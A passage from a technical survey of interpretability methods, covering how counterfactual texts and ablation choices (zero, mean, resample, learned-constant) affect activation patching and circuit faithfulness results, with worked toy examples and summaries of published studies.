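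The second of these texts also contains a change that Gat and colleagues do not discuss. In the sentence about taste, "Another strange thing I've noticed" became "What's more peculiar". The symptom stayed the same, as the prompt required, but the words and their positions changed. This hardly matters for a study of the classifier's output, but a patching experiment would have to deal with both the different words and their different positions.

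The travel-blog sentence raises the same choice. If the question is what the city contributes, the landmark, the river and the dish should all change, because all three depend on where the writer was. If the question is what the word "Colosseum" contributes, the Tiber and the carbonara should stay, but then the traveller walks from the Louvre to the Tiber. The model may react to that contradiction, which is another unintended change.

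One edit is a poor estimate of a total effect when the editor changes the throat in one attempt and not in the next. Gat and colleagues therefore generate several counterfactuals per text and average the results:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[f(x'_i) - f(x)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output and $x'_1,\dots,x'_K$ are the edited versions. Gat and colleagues tested this on five sentiment classifiers and 24 kinds of change to restaurant reviews for which human editors had written reference counterfactuals. With ChatGPT as the editor and no worked examples in the prompt, the average error against the human versions was 0.32 for one edit and 0.29 for ten. For a small model trained on human edits, the error fell from 0.28 with one edit to 0.24 with ten. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a mistake the editor makes every time, such as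 praising the food. When making the cough milder, the editor may also soften the sore throat more or less often than a milder cough really would. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the edits to correct for this.

Instead of generating a new review, they also tried searching a collection for an existing one with the desired service and otherwise similar content. This was up to 1,000 times faster, but its error was 0.52, compared with 0.66 for a random review. When the collection happened to contain the human-written counterfactual, the error was only 0.09, so the higher error comes mostly from a lack of good matches in the collection.

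All of these results concern outputs. Gat and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box and never patch it.

### Estimating the effect of unintended changes

For patching, we can write the problem as a sum. Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the edited text, and $x^*$ an ideal edit that changes only the intended feature. In the notation of the first section, where $M$ is the output measure and $a$ the patched activation:

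$$\underbrace{M(x\mid a=a_{x'})-M(x)}_{\text{measured effect}} = \underbrace{M(x\mid a=a_{x^*})-M(x)}_{\text{intended change}} + \underbrace{M(x\mid a=a_{x'})-M(x\mid a=a_{x^*})}_{\text{unintended changes}}$$

This holds by definition, but $x^*$ is unavailable. A control edit $x^c$ rewrites the text about as much as $x'$ does but leaves the feature unchanged, so its patching effect, $M(x\mid a=a_{x^c})-M(x)$, can serve as an estimate of the last term.

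Suppose that the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the original sentence. The editor replaces "Colosseum" with "Louvre" and, unasked, "walked down to the Tiber" with "strolled down to the river". Patching one head at the last token with its value from this text lowers the difference to 2.2, an effect of −1.8. The control keeps "Colosseum" and has only the stroll to the river. Patching from the control gives 3.5, an effect of −0.5. That leaves −1.3 for the landmark, and more than a quarter of the measured effect came from something else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

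The subtraction assumes that the effects of the two changes add up, but they may not if the two clues are redundant. If either the Colosseum or the Tiber is enough for the head to signal "Rome", removing only the Tiber does nothing, and the control effect is zero. The edited text removes the Colosseum as well, so the loss of the Tiber does matter there, and the control misses its effect.

A researcher can make a control by asking the same editor to reword the text without changing the feature, or by putting the original feature back into the edited text. If "Colosseum" fits back in cleanly, the restored text is more useful as half of a minimal pair than as a control. It differs from the edited text only in the landmark, so the pair needs no correction, although neither text is the sentence that the traveller wrote. Control edits are therefore most useful when the unintended changes, such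 as a smoother style or a friendlier tone, are too diffuse to undo.

It also helps to make several controls per text. Some can have large positive effects and others large negative ones, so that the average is near zero. A researcher who ranks heads by effect size should compare the heads' effects with the spread of the control effects as well as their average.

The misspecified counterfactuals of Gat and colleagues resemble control edits because they change a concept other than the one under study. But Gat and colleagues used them as negative examples to train the search method, not as a correction. Two studies that derive counterfactual texts from a model's own computation did make such comparisons, but on the texts themselves and without patching.

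### Holding the sampling noise fixed

A researcher can change the model instead of editing a text, and ask what the changed model would have written. This is difficult because a language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so even two runs of an unchanged model produce different texts.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, remove this source of difference. They use the fact that one can sample a token by adding an independent random number to every logit and taking the highest sum:

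$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\left[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\right]$$

If the random numbers $u_t(w)$ follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the model's probabilities. All the randomness now sits in $u$, and the counterfactual is the text that the altered model writes with the same $u$. For an existing text, nobody knows $u$, so the algorithm draws values that could have produced it:

1. At each position, the original model computes its logits from the preceding tokens.
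2. The algorithm draws a sum for the token that actually occurred, and then draws a lower sum for every other token, so that the observed one wins.
3. Subtracting the logits from these sums leaves the noise.
4. The altered model generates a text, adding the stored noise to its own logits at each position.

Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" have logits of 3 and 2 and Gumbel noise of 0.2 and 0.4. "Paris" is sampled because it has the higher total, 3.2 to 2.4. If a change to the model turns the logits into 2 and 4 and the noise stays the same, "Rome" has the higher total, 4.4 to 2.2. If the change doesn't affect the logits, the same token is sampled again. Other sampling methods can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the result depends partly on the choice of Gumbel noise.

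Ravfogel and colleagues tested methods meant to change one thing in a model. With one of them, MEMIT, they edited some of GPT2-XL's weights so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, and generated a counterfactual version of each text. Hardly any of these texts would have mentioned the Louvre, so they serve as a control that a perfectly targeted edit would have left unchanged. The two versions differed by about 10–15% in edit distance, even though MEMIT was the most precise of the methods. Small deviations grow because a single different token changes the context for every later one.

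On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, the change worked in only 54.6% of the counterfactuals, and the rest still had the museum in Paris. Where the city changed, other details did too. For example, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 by "Bernard le Gendre" became one founded in Rome in 1108 by "Pope Hadrian". Ravfogel and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The weight change may have damaged the model, or the model may already have associated places with what goes on there. A pope is a plausible founder in Rome, so if the second explanation is right, he is part of the total effect of the move, much as the sore throat can be part of the total effect of the cough.

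For patching, such pairs would have identical tokens up to the first difference, which is convenient, and often little in common after it.

### Turning an edited representation back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, change a text by editing its vector. They use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, on a short biography. They then shift the vector from the region typical of men's biographies to the one typical of women's, or the reverse. A second model, trained to invert the encoder, generates the text that fits the new vector. The changes in the text should show which words the encoder associates with gender, including some that a person working from a list of pronouns would overlook.

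The intended change of gender mostly succeeded. Human annotators read 82% of the biographies shifted from female to male as being about a man, up from 3% before the shift. For biographies shifted from male to female, the share they read as being about a woman rose from 10% to 86%.

The shift also introduced stereotypes into the texts. A lawyer named Barry Wax handles "a variety of different issues" in Florida. After the shift from male to female, Ms. Wax practises labour law, real estate, bankruptcy and family law, and a stronger shift adds child custody. Across thousands of biographies, the same shift made "maternal" and "domestic" more frequent and "hardware" and "enterprise" less frequent. These changes could reflect how the encoder represents gender, which is what the method is meant to reveal. But the date of the lawyer's award also changed, from 2017–2018 to 2016, and that is hard to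 explain as part of how the encoder represents gender.

To separate some of these changes, Avitan and colleagues ran a control in which they encoded biographies as vectors and decoded them without shifting the vectors. The average perplexity under the language model Mistral 7B was 22.62 for the originals, 18.17 after decoding with no shift, and 18.29 after the simpler of their two gender shifts. So the drop came from encoding and decoding, and the gender shift raised perplexity by only 0.12. The same comparison on patching effects would show how much of an effect comes from the rewriting alone.

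The inverter receives one averaged vector for the whole biography, so the tokens it generates don't necessarily align with the original positions. Avitan and colleagues used the texts to interpret their vector edits and to train fairer classifiers, but not for patching.

### Contrasting whole responses

In the examples so far, a single label or next token shows whether the behaviour changed. For a poem or a refusal, the behaviour runs through the whole response. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, built a method for such cases and, unlike the studies above, used their pairs to patch activations. Generative Causal Mediation contrasts both the prompts and the responses. For each of three tasks, they made 50 pairs of prompts:

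| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Origin of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a flower. | Instructions to plant a bomb. | Written by hand, with a different word changed in each pair |
| Flattery | "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." | "I hate this haiku. Critique it for me." | Haikus from a website in a fixed frame |
| Verse | "Respond in prose", then a question | "Respond in verse", then the same question | Questions written by GPT-4o |

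A template or a person thus supplies the contrast between the prompts, while the model under study writes the two responses itself, always choosing the most likely token. A judge model confirms that the concept is present in one response and absent from the other. (For the refusal task, the main text describes the contrasting responses as harmful, but the appendix makes clear that they are refusals.)

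The experiment then runs the model on the original prompt $p$, gives one attention head the output that it has on the contrasting prompt $p'$, and scores both stored responses, $r$ and $r'$:

$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r' \mid p,\; z \leftarrow z_{p'}) - \log \pi(r \mid p,\; z \leftarrow z_{p'})$$

Here $z$ is the head's output and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the log-probabilities of the verse and prose responses are −200 and −90 without a patch, and −180 and −95 with it. The patch changes the difference between verse and prose from −110 to −85, a shift of 25 towards verse. The formula returns −85 because it doesn't subtract the unpatched difference. That difference is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change how the heads rank.

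This design avoids much of the alignment problem. The patched values come from the prompts, which differ at one token position in the refusal and flattery tasks. The responses can have any length and wording, because the model only scores them and no activations are patched between them.

To test the ranking, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the model towards refusal, criticism or verse by changing the outputs of the top heads while it was writing. A response counted as a success only if the judge gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a human in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on what it was judging. Across three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, three ways of steering and 120 settings of strength and number of heads, steering with heads chosen by patching succeeded in 40% of cases on average. A gradient-based approximation of patching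 did equally well. The success rate was 34% for heads chosen by linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a head's output reveals the concept, and 27% for random heads. Ranking heads by setting each one's output to zero, which needs no contrasting prompt, did no better than chance, with a success rate of 26%.

The average gap of 13 points over random heads is good evidence that the pairs carry information about where to intervene, but the average covers very different cases. For flattery, steering a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time on the original prompts, so success on that task is little evidence that the particular heads matter. For verse, the probes sometimes did much better than patching, for example 45% against 20% with one way of steering the Qwen model. Steering all heads at once worked as well as steering the selected ones on some models and tasks.

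Comparing against random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters, but it leaves open what the pairs contrast. "Flower" and "bomb" differ in topic as well as in danger. Using a new word in each of the 50 pairs should average out the individual topics, but not what the dangerous ones have in common, such as violence. One steered response refuses to write a speech promoting peace on the grounds that it could be seen as "promoting or glorifying violence". The heads may therefore carry the impression that a request is violent, which then leads to refusal. This would fit the paper's hypothesis that harmfulness mediates refusal. In the flattery task, every pair uses the same two words, so averaging can't separate the user's opinion from the words "love" and "hate".

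An easy control would be to patch from "Instructions to plant a tree" into "Instructions to plant a flower", which changes the topic but keeps the request harmless. The same two responses can be used for scoring. If patching a head also makes the refusal more likely in this control, the head is probably responding to something other than danger.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested the steering on prompts from other datasets. The success rate was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model. For flattery it was only 10–30%, even though steering almost any heads had worked on the original haiku prompts.

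## Zero, mean and resample ablation: what each replacement removes

Making a good counterfactual for the travel-blog sentence requires editing the text, checking the model's answer and sometimes running a control. Researchers can skip this work by replacing an activation with a value that doesn't come from a particular second text, such as zeros or an average over many texts. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness require many such values. Each kind of value removes different information, so a component can look essential under one and irrelevant under another.

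### Five values to write over an activation

Let $a(x)$ be the activation on text $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the texts in the reference set. For any vector $v$, let $L(x,v)$ measure how much the model's prediction on $x$ changes when $v$ replaces $a(x)$, for instance as a KL divergence.

| Ablation | Value written over $a(x)$ | Does it depend on $x$? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i)$ | No |
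| Paired resample | $a(x')$, where $x'$ is the counterfactual made from $x$ | Yes |
| Random resample | $a(x_j)$, with $j$ drawn at random | No |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(x_i, v)$ | No |

A further variant, which Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object circuit, averages over counterfactual texts instead of clean ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the learned constant in the last row. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of $x$, and partial if it isn't. A paired resample is partial because the counterfactual for "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" keeps the office and the book, so the replacement can still carry information about the original sentence. Keeping these details makes the comparison controlled, but a paired resample therefore can't show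 how the model performs with no information about $x$ from that component.

### One activation, four results

Suppose an activation $a$ is 4 on half of the texts and 6 on the other half, and the rest of the model outputs $(a-5)^2$. The output is 1 on every text. Resampling may turn a 4 into a 6 or the reverse, but the output stays at 1. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, changes the output to 0, and replacing it with zero changes the output to 25.

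Resample ablation correctly shows that the model does not use the difference between 4 and 6, since swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged. Mean ablation changes the output only because it inserts 5, a value that no text produces. The learned constant can be either 4 or 6, since both reproduce the normal output. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent starting from the mean, but this toy function is flat at 5, so gradient descent starting exactly there would never move.

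Zero ablation's result of 25 depends on an arbitrary feature of how the model stores its numbers. We could rebuild the model so that the activation is −1 or 1 and the next step squares it. The new model would compute the same output for every text, and mean and resample ablation would give the same results as before, but zero ablation would give 0 instead of 25.

Resampling is not always the best replacement. Suppose a second activation $b$ always equals $a$, and the model outputs $(a-b)^2$, which is normally 0.

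| Replacement for $a$ | Output $(a-5)^2$, normally 1 | Output $(a-b)^2$, normally 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample | 1 | 0 or 4, on average 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 25 | 16 or 36, on average 26 |
| Learned constant | 1 | 1 |

In half of the resampled runs, $a$ and $b$ contradict each other, which never happens in normal runs. The mean lies between the two possible values and does less damage.

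### What stays constant across the reference set

We can split any activation into the average over the reference set and the text's own deviation from it:

$$a(x) = \bar a + \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)$$

In the example, the average is 5 and the deviation is −1 or +1. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the deviation with one from another text.

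Resampling keeps any other property that all reference texts share. Both 4 and 6 are at a distance of 1 from 5, and the output depends on this distance. Replacing either value with their mean, 5, reduces the distance to 0.

If the reference set contains only indirect object sentences, mean and resample ablation leave the expectation of a name intact, just as the edits to the names did. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) therefore suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model chooses between names. However, zero ablation also removes everything else that is constant in the component's output, including whatever it contributes to ordinary grammar.

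The researcher has to choose a reference set for the travel-blog sentence, and this choice works much like the choice of a counterfactual. If all the reference texts end in "our last evening in", the mean at the last token keeps the information that a place name comes next and removes the information that points to Rome. If they are random web pages, the mean keeps hardly any of either, so ablation damages both. If they are all blog posts about Rome, the mean keeps both, and ablation may show no effect. The travel-blog sentence can't be its own reference set, because the mean over a single text is that text's own activation. A learned constant fitted to that sentence alone fails in the same way, because the original activation already gives a loss of zero.

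### Removing information and adding false information

The toy examples show two ways a replacement can harm a prediction, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the text, while spoofing inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the text as a different one, or create a contradiction that never occurred in training. The mismatch between $a$ and $b$ is an example of spoofing.

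Li and Janson want a component's importance to reflect only the effect of deleting it. They ask how well the model could do without the component, and measure this by the loss when the best constant replaces the component's output. No total ablation can achieve a lower loss. A random replacement is drawn independently of the text, so its expected loss is the average of the losses under the constants it could take, and the best constant's loss can't be higher than that average.

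They then compared the ablations on single attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small in the indirect object task. The paired counterfactuals replaced all names with random ones. The table shows the typical size of each ablation's effect relative to optimal ablation, calculated from the paper's median ratios, and how well its ranking of the components agrees with the ranking under paired resampling.

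| Ablation | Effect relative to optimal | Rank correlation with paired resample |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactuals | 3.2 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Paired resample | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, more than four-fifths of the effect of random resampling comes from adding false information rather than from losing true information. Paired resampling does much better because the two sentences share most of their tokens, so the replacement rarely conflicts with the rest of the model. Ordinary text has no such pairs, and the learned constant gives the ranking closest to the one paired resampling would have given.

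*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, recommends random resampling despite its larger effects, and bases this on the claim being tested. A realistic claim is that the activation carries no information relevant to the task, although the model may rely on it having its usual range of values. Replacing the activation with one from another text preserves this range and removes only the link to the current text. The claim that the model never reads the activation is less realistic, because it implies that one could overwrite the activation with enormous numbers, which would break almost any model.

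Zero and mean ablation can give misleading results. Suppose a model's numerical answers happen to rise whenever a certain module outputs its average value. Mean ablation will then seem to help on texts where the model's answers are too low and to hurt where they are too high, even if the module has no bearing on the task. Or suppose the model has learned to switch to a spare module whenever the main one outputs its average value. Mean ablation triggers the switch, so the answer stays accurate and the main module appears unimportant. A resampled value is ordinary enough not to trigger the switch, so the answer gets worse.

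The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the information is irrelevant in Redwood Research's sense, neither random resampling nor the best learned constant has any effect. Random resampling is thus a demanding test of irrelevance. But if a component does matter, the size of the resampling effect is a poor measure of how much, because contradictions inflate it. A learned constant measures importance better, but it can miss a component whose job another one duplicates, since a neutral value lets the other component do that job.

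Li and Janson also tested whole circuits, replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with its own learned constant. For the indirect object task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, the distance from the full model's predictions was 32% lower than with paired resampling, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with random resampling. The gains over the mean and random resampling follow largely from the argument above, which guarantees that a well-trained constant beats both. That argument does not cover paired resampling, because it is only a partial ablation.

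Li and Janson's other evidence comes from circuits that researchers worked out by hand for the indirect object and greater-than tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a distance only 29% and 42% lower than the handmade ones. Under the other ablations, an automatic search found smaller circuits with a distance 70% to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the handmade circuits probably contain the important parts, so if they score poorly under an ablation, the ablation is probably at fault. How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts those circuits.

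Mueller and colleagues include optimal ablation in their benchmark, but they train the constant to predict the right next tokens in the dataset, whereas Li and Janson train it to reproduce the full model's predictions. The two goals can differ when the model is often wrong. Mueller and colleagues train for at most 1,000 steps and stop early if the loss on held-out texts has not improved for 150 steps.

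A learned constant can also hide part of a text. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a constant, whereas earlier work had added noise to them. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% normally, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The resulting map is sharper. The method needs no second text of matching length, but it does need many prompts with a marked subject, which a researcher would have to find or label in ordinary text.

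### Resampling only among equivalent texts

Random resampling tests the claim that a component doesn't matter. Researchers usually also claim that other components matter in a particular way, for example that a head passes on which city a landmark is in. Causal scrubbing tests such a claim by allowing only replacements that should make no difference if the claim is true. If the original text is about a landmark in Rome, the head's replacement must come from another text about a landmark in Rome, such as the Pantheon.

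Redwood Research explains the rule with a small network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. Part C and the third number should be irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), we may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3, even though B's check would fail on that input. We may replace C's activation with one from any input.

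The full procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a text from the dataset and start at the output.
2. For each part that feeds into the current one and that the hypothesis calls important, find all texts on which the hypothesised variable has the same value, and draw one of them at random.
3. Repeat step 2 for that part and its new text, until the procedure reaches the input.
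4. For the parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, draw any text. All unimportant inputs to the same part share one draw.
5. Compute the output from these mixed activations, repeat for many texts, and compare the average performance with the normal model's.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same. In the toy model that outputs $(a-b)^2$, unrestricted resampling of $a$ raises the output from 0 to an average of 2. If the hypothesis is that $a$ encodes which half of the texts the current text is in, we may draw replacements for $a$ only from that half, and the output stays at 0.

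The test checks whether a hypothesis correctly predicts which texts a part of the model treats as equivalent. A wrong hypothesis can still pass, as Redwood Research acknowledges. A hypothesis with a very detailed variable is also hard to refute, because it leaves few texts to draw from and so permits few swaps. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of separate paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical.

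On ordinary text, researchers also have to label every text in the dataset with the value of the hypothesised variable. This is easy if the variable is whether the first number is greater than 3, but laborious if it is the city the traveller has been describing. The rule also doesn't specify which position in the new text corresponds to the current one.

### Which tokens go into the mean

A mean has the same problem with positions. Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each token position of the indirect object template, from about seven examples per template:

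$$\bar a_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_t(x_i)$$

This works because position $t$ has the same role, such as "last token of the landmark" or "token just before the answer", in every sentence with the same template. Positions in ordinary text don't have fixed roles, so we need either a mean for each role or a single mean over all tokens.

An invented example shows how the three ablations differ. An activation has the value 9 at a landmark, 5 at the last token and 1 at every other token. Our reference set has two texts, one of five tokens and one of seven.

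| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 1 | 9 (landmark) | 1 | 1 | 5 (last) | | |
| Second text | 1 | 1 | 9 (landmark) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (last) |
| Mean by position | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean by role, first text | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | | |
| Mean by role, second text | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean over all tokens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

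The activation depends only on a token's role, so an ablation meant to remove differences between the texts should leave it unchanged. Only the mean by role does this. The mean by position changes the 9 at each landmark to a 5 because the other text has a different kind of word there. Only the longer text reaches positions 6 and 7, so the mean there is that text's own activation and nothing is ablated. A circuit test that used the mean by position on texts of different lengths would therefore ablate the ends of the longest texts less than everything else.

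The mean over all tokens needs no alignment and gives every position the same replacement. But it removes information about the kind of token (a landmark or a verb, for example) and its position, as well as information that distinguishes one text from another. A large effect might then mean only that the model relies on the token's position in the sentence.

A mean by role avoids both problems but depends on the labels. If the label "landmark" covers both famous ruins and railway stations, the mean averages them together, and if a role occurs only once in the reference set, the mean is again the original activation. The mean can also combine early and late positions, which removes some information about absolute position. Random resampling also requires matching tokens, because the researcher must decide which token in the other text supplies the value.

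### The 87% that depends on the ablation

These choices can change the result of even the best-known circuit test. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on indirect object sentences and ablated every attention head outside their circuit, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They replaced each head's output with its mean at the same position over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

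Miller and colleagues repeated the test and varied one choice at a time. They report these changes for the same circuit:

| Choice | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | The activation from a single three-name sentence instead of the mean | Lower |
| What to ablate | Single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Positions | Ablating at every position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
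| Reference set | More three-name sentences in the mean | Higher with every increase |
| Order of names | The giver's name comes first in the opening instead of second | Higher |
| Averaging | Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The difference between the mean and a single sentence was statistically clear for ablating whole heads, but not for ablating connections. The single sentence probably scored lower because it inserts three specific wrong names, while the mean averages over many names. This would also explain the effect of a larger reference set, since an average over seven sentences still contains traces of their particular names.

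Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes only what one later component receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and positions, so the test that ablates connections at specific positions matches their claim most closely. Its median score was well above 100%, which means the circuit alone gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole model does, so it is not a faithful copy of the model. Some of the other combinations scored below 0%.

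The effect of averaging comes from sentences on which the full model has a small logit difference. Suppose that the model has differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. In the real data, some sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even without such outliers, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model on average but fails to on many individual sentences. Anyone who wants to explain a single text, such as the travel-blog sentence, can't rely on the average.

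Results for the other circuits also depended on the replacement. One circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the mean replaced all activations, the model's accuracy was at chance, about one third. When activations from a paired prompt replaced them, the model was never right, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% under paired resampling. This doesn't refute the original study, which only aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, but it shows that paired resampling can push the model toward a wrong answer.

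Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model, so we can't check on one whether one of these ablations finds the circuit and the others don't. Miller and colleagues ran this check on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from programs, so they knew the algorithms exactly. One of these transformers outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

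In this model, one connection leads from the input directly to the attention head in the second layer, which uses it only to get each token's position. Resampling leaves the output unchanged because a value from the same position in another input carries the same information. Zero ablation removes that information and breaks the computation, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

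Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search algorithms that ablate by resampling, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer for this model. None of the algorithms fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer and had all three algorithms search over connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Both circuits are correct, but for different ablation methods. A mean over all tokens would presumably make the connection necessary again, because it averages over tokens at different positions. Researchers who switch to such a mean because their texts differ in length may therefore also get a different circuit.

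### A ranking that changed little

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which looks for backup heads, reports a much more stable result. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three main name mover heads lowers the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ranking heads by single ablations tends to miss these eight, since they do little while the name movers work.

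Their method ablates each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the set $S$ of name movers, and ranks the heads by the increase in the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $E$ measures how much the ablation changes the model's whole output distribution. Gong and colleagues repeated the ranking with four replacement values. For the mean, they averaged each head's activations over all tokens of 96 prompts. For random resampling, they drew one activation per head from any prompt and position and used it for both measurements. The Gaussian values were random vectors with the same mean and spread as the head's real activations. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

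| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Random resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Increase after removing the name movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The ranking by increase varies by only 0.033, compared with 0.150 for single ablations. The subtraction probably helps, because any damage a replacement value does whether or not the name movers are present appears in both measurements and at least partly cancels. Using the same random draw for both measurements keeps chance differences between draws out of the score.

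This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because an AUC and a faithfulness score measure different things. An ablation that doubled every score would leave the ranking and its AUC unchanged. The AUC is also a poor guide to which heads a researcher would pick. With zero ablation and an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were among the eight known backups. The test covers one circuit in one small model, on sentences from a template. Still, the result suggests that researchers without good grounds for choosing a replacement value are safer comparing two measurements that share it than reporting either one alone. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues compare means taken by position, by role and over all tokens, so their work doesn't measure the effect of that choice in a trained model.

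### Activations that the model would not produce

Every ablation discussed so far can put the model into a state that no text would cause. With zeros or a mean, the new vector may be unnatural. With resampling, each vector comes from a real text but may not fit the vectors around it. Grant, Han and colleagues call such states divergent and ask when they make an experiment misleading (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025).

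Divergence from natural activations is hard to avoid when a patch combines coordinates from different activations. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates in this way eventually produces points outside any natural region, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

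Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in practice for three methods that change part of an activation. One adds the average difference in activations between two classes of inputs. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions in an activation hold a hypothesised variable and swaps the values along them. For all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations are from each other. They didn't measure zero, mean or resample ablation of whole components.

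Some divergence from natural activations can be harmless. The later layers may be unaffected by changes in the direction the activation moved, or their output may depend only on whether a value is positive or negative. In the second case, a swap can produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally and still give the correct output, because every sign is correct. This is harmless for a claim about what the model outputs, but it might not be for a claim about the exact values the model computes.

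Other divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", because it makes the model use a pathway that natural activations leave inactive. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a hand-built network that has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their sum is above zero. Natural activations of class A give sums of 0.25 and 0.5, through the first two units. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B activations also gives a sum of 0.5, which changes the answer to A as predicted. But this sum comes from the third unit, which no natural activation switches on, so the experiment shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

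The same numbers also show a problem with mean ablation that Grant and colleagues don't discuss. The average of the two natural class A activations gives a sum of exactly 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A, even though it assigns both originals to that class. The average fails for the same reason as the 5 in the first toy example. This limits one safeguard they propose, moving a changed activation to the nearest weighted average of natural ones, because that average can still be an activation the network never produces.

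Harmful divergence can also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network adds a context value to the hidden units and outputs class C if that value is high enough. Without the intervention, the value must be at least 1 to produce C. With the intervention, the network outputs A for context values below 0.75 and C for values above that, so testing the intervention only at 0.5 would not reveal the problem.

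As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. They take the variable values that the changed activation $\hat h$ is supposed to have, find natural activations with the same values, and average these into a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The Counterfactual Latent loss penalises the distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

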